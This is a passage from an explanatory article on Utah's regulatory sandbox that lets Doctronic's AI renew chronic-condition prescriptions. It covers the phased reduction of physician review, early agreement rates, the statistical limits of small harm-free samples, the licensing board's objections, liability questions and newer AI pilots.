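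The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they aren't used to interviewing patients without advising them. The supervisor in this design has full authority and probably enough time, but gets nearly all her information from the model. If g-AMIE never asks the 72-year-old how many pillows he sleeps on, the supervising physician has to think of the question herself.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

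Utah is testing the effects of gradually reducing physician review of AI prescription renewals. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, an American company with a health chatbot, could use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited period, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

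A patient proves his identity and photographs the label on his medicine. The software checks that the names match, then looks up his prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. The AI then asks him why he takes the drug and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply.

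The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a physician when:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose
- the case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex
- pieces of information conflict
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a physician. Patients also need to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

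These triggers combine fixed rules with a model's judgement. Ordinary code can compare two doses, but a model has to judge what is "too complex" because the agreement gives no threshold.

The 192 entries on the drug list vary widely in risk. They include vitamin E and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and several antidepressants. The 72-year-old could renew furosemide, a common diuretic for heart failure, and most of the other drugs he is likely to take.

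### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physicians' review in stages:

| Phase | Cases a physician reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| One: first 250 patients | Every renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two: next 1,000 patients | Every renewal | After it has taken effect |
| Three: everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | After it has taken effect |

The largest change comes between phases one and two, although a physician reviews every renewal in both. In phase two, the physician reviews the renewal after it is issued, so the patient may already be taking the tablets when the physician decides against them.

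Other accounts describe the phases differently. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, counts the first 250 patients overall. The agreement supports Healthesystems' version. With nine drug classes, counting by class would mean 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, while counting overall means an average of about 28 patients per class, and perhaps only a handful on blood thinners. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every case.

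The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum values. The state later told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but gave no number. The measures added for phase three are patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but it might never hear about a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed.

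### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

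A second physician then looked at the renewals that the first had not approved. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 655 |
| Only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Neither agrees without more information | 22 |
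| AI escalates to a physician | 280 |
| Physician finds the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Physician finds it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is generous because only disputed renewals are described as getting a second opinion, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved, just as clinicians often disagreed about the same home readings.

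Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They judged each one on the information the AI had gathered, so the results mainly show that the AI draws acceptable conclusions from its own interviews. The results are much weaker evidence that it asks the right questions or gets true answers. Suppose the 72-year-old tells the AI that his furosemide is working well, but a blood test shows that his kidneys are failing. Surescripts doesn't contain that test, so the AI and the reviewing physician might both rely on his answer and approve the renewal.

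An inattentive reviewer would also produce a high agreement rate. Doctronic could test its physicians' attention by mixing a few deliberately faulty renewals with the real ones, logging them so that none reached a pharmacy, and counting how many the physicians stopped. Without such a test, the 91% agreement rate could reflect good recommendations, lax review or both. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

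The published figures measure how often the AI and physicians agreed, not patients' health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states, in a status report about three months after the launch, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate" in the cases where its AI and its physicians disagreed. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the state considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

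### What 250 cases without harm can show

Suppose the AI renews prescriptions for 250 patients and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true chance of serious harm is p for each patient, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is usually taken to be the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

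(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Patients without serious harm | The true rate could be as high as | Harmed among 100,000 patients, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but phase one is too small to distinguish a very safe system from one that seriously harms 1 patient in 100. The uncertainty is greater for individual drugs. If 20 of the 250 patients take a blood thinner and none is harmed, the rate among patients taking those drugs could still be as high as 14%.

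Even these limits are too optimistic for deciding whether to remove review. In phase one, a physician can stop a dangerous renewal, so a clean record describes the AI and the physician working together. Estimating the AI's own rate of serious harm requires counting the renewals that would probably have caused such harm without intervention. In phase two, the AI's renewals take effect before anyone checks them, which gives more direct evidence but exposes patients to the risk.

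The calculation also assumes that somebody notices any harm and that the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing where it was overly cautious. That may be sensible, but it changes the threshold used for the first patients. Having no recorded harm among them would then be weaker evidence that the new version is safe, especially for patients whom the old version would have escalated.

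Phase three would detect rare errors slowly. If the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is dangerous, a 5–10% sample would include a dangerous renewal on average once every 10 to 20 months, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Sampling is much better at detecting common faults. If physicians would question 9% of renewals, as they did in phase one, a monthly sample of 50 to 100 should contain between four and nine that they would question.

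Physicians who review a random sample of renewals also spend most of their time on low-risk drugs. They would probably prevent more harm in the same number of hours if they checked every renewal of apixaban and almost none of vitamin E.

### The case for going ahead

The state's main argument is that failing to renew a prescription can also hurt people. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It also cites a figure of 22.1% for Utah adults without a primary-care provider. Some of them may wait weeks or months for a first appointment, while the AI can answer in minutes, at night and in several languages.

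This is a serious argument because the treatment threshold also depends on the harm of refusing a renewal. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may be worse off than one whose renewal nobody checked. But the pilot can prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, including for people who can't afford the drug. Nobody has yet shown that Doctronic's patients take their medicines more reliably.

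The memorandum also compares the AI with ordinary practice. Physicians often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. A Utah pharmacist can already give a patient an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. On this view, requiring Doctronic to obtain the full medical record would hold it to a standard that many clinicians don't meet.

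The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person. Drug Topics (2026) includes a related objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril and Doctronic's AI can't. The office also accepts that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

The office nevertheless recommended a fairly weak remedy. Doctronic would have to encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their medical record or have a free video appointment, but those who declined could still use the service. The office reasoned that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's proposal to require current laboratory results for blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which are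 all on the list. The office proposed no such requirement for furosemide, the diuretic in our example.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April, it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust doses and make sure the drug still works. Otherwise a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

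The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board is only advisory. The department invited the board to examine the results and comment on future pilots, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

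The department's first point is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension if the physicians review carefully. It doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three. The American College of Physicians opposes moving to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

The dispute has already shown the value of outside review. Clinical experts had examined the drug list before launch and removed several medicines, but flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, was still on it when members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The AI office then proposed removing flecainide and having Doctronic ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal, with any "yes" going to a physician. This fixed rule around the language model would cover a danger that the agreement had left to general instructions.

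### Who is responsible for a bad renewal?

The clinician who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, both to patients who sue and to the licensing authority. The Doctronic agreement treats these two kinds of responsibility differently.

Utah has agreed not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It has also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if that clinician had no direct contact with the patient. This seems fair to a clinician who never saw the case, but it means a renewal can carry a clinician's name without the professional accountability that a name on a prescription usually implies.

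Under the agreement, patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic is responsible for monitoring and operating its system. But according to the state's May memorandum, the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

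Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company like this is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is, mostly because no one has brought the question to them. Alan Smith, the licensing board's chair, speaking for himself, raised the same question in comments reported by Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

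A patient who sued would need to show what the AI asked, what he answered and why it approved the drug. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point, but the agreement exempts its AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The patient may therefore have no easy way to get the logs. Public Citizen wants regulators to require records of what information the system used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. Such records would also help to assess whether the physicians' review works.

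The agreement doesn't waive any federal law. Public Citizen reports that several legal scholars think autonomous prescribing systems are probably medical devices, which the FDA regulates.

### The position in October 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. If the state has not yet counted 250 patients, the five-month results come from fewer than that. The agreement expires in late October 2026, 12 months after its signing, unless the state grants the one extension allowed, which can last up to another 12 months. Doctronic may well reach the end of the original term without renewing any prescription unsupervised.

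The state has meanwhile been adding pilots. By April it had an agreement with Legion Health, which uses AI for refills of some psychiatric medicines. On 5 October it announced three more, described in Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*:

| Company | What the AI does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| August AI | Renews about 148 drugs for chronic conditions | No new prescriptions or dose changes; lower-risk drugs first |
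| Nolla Health | Supports treatment of mild to moderate acne | Utah dermatologists help oversee it; serious cases go to a clinician |
| Expect Fitness | Helps with intake, treatment plans and follow-up in pelvic physical therapy | Licensed therapists treat the patients remotely |

August AI's terms address several criticisms of the Doctronic pilot. The state says they include a list of drugs graded by risk, clearer rules on liability, better access to medical records and third-party evaluation. Each pilot initially lasts 12 months, and the companies must notify the state before starting.

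Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's by letting AI write first prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that these will be for acne, with three stages of physician review. In June, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had said he worried that renewals would lead to other medical decisions. Mello raised a similar concern about scope creep, in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. Acne is a comparatively low-risk place to begin, as Utah's AI office argues, but starting a drug requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal relies on one a clinician has already made. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

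Utah has also signed framework agreements with its two largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, whose departments can now propose pilots. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an Intermountain executive who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. If he is right, less physician time will be available for review just as more AI systems need it.

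Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the innovation chief at University of Utah Health, gave an example of review working well. An AI tool searched a young patient's long record and found that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling asked the patient, who confirmed it and was then treated for a dangerous heart rhythm. One success shows little about how often such tools are right. But Hotaling could check the AI's claim with someone who knew the answer, which Doctronic's reviewers may not be able to do.

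There may also be a federal route. ARPA-H, a research agency within the US health department, has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to develop AI agents that help manage cardiovascular disease and get them authorised by the FDA. For a patient like the 72-year-old, such an agent could eventually change the dose of his diuretic as well as renew it, as managing heart failure often requires. An authorised agent could also be used in every state, while Utah's agreements cover only Utah.
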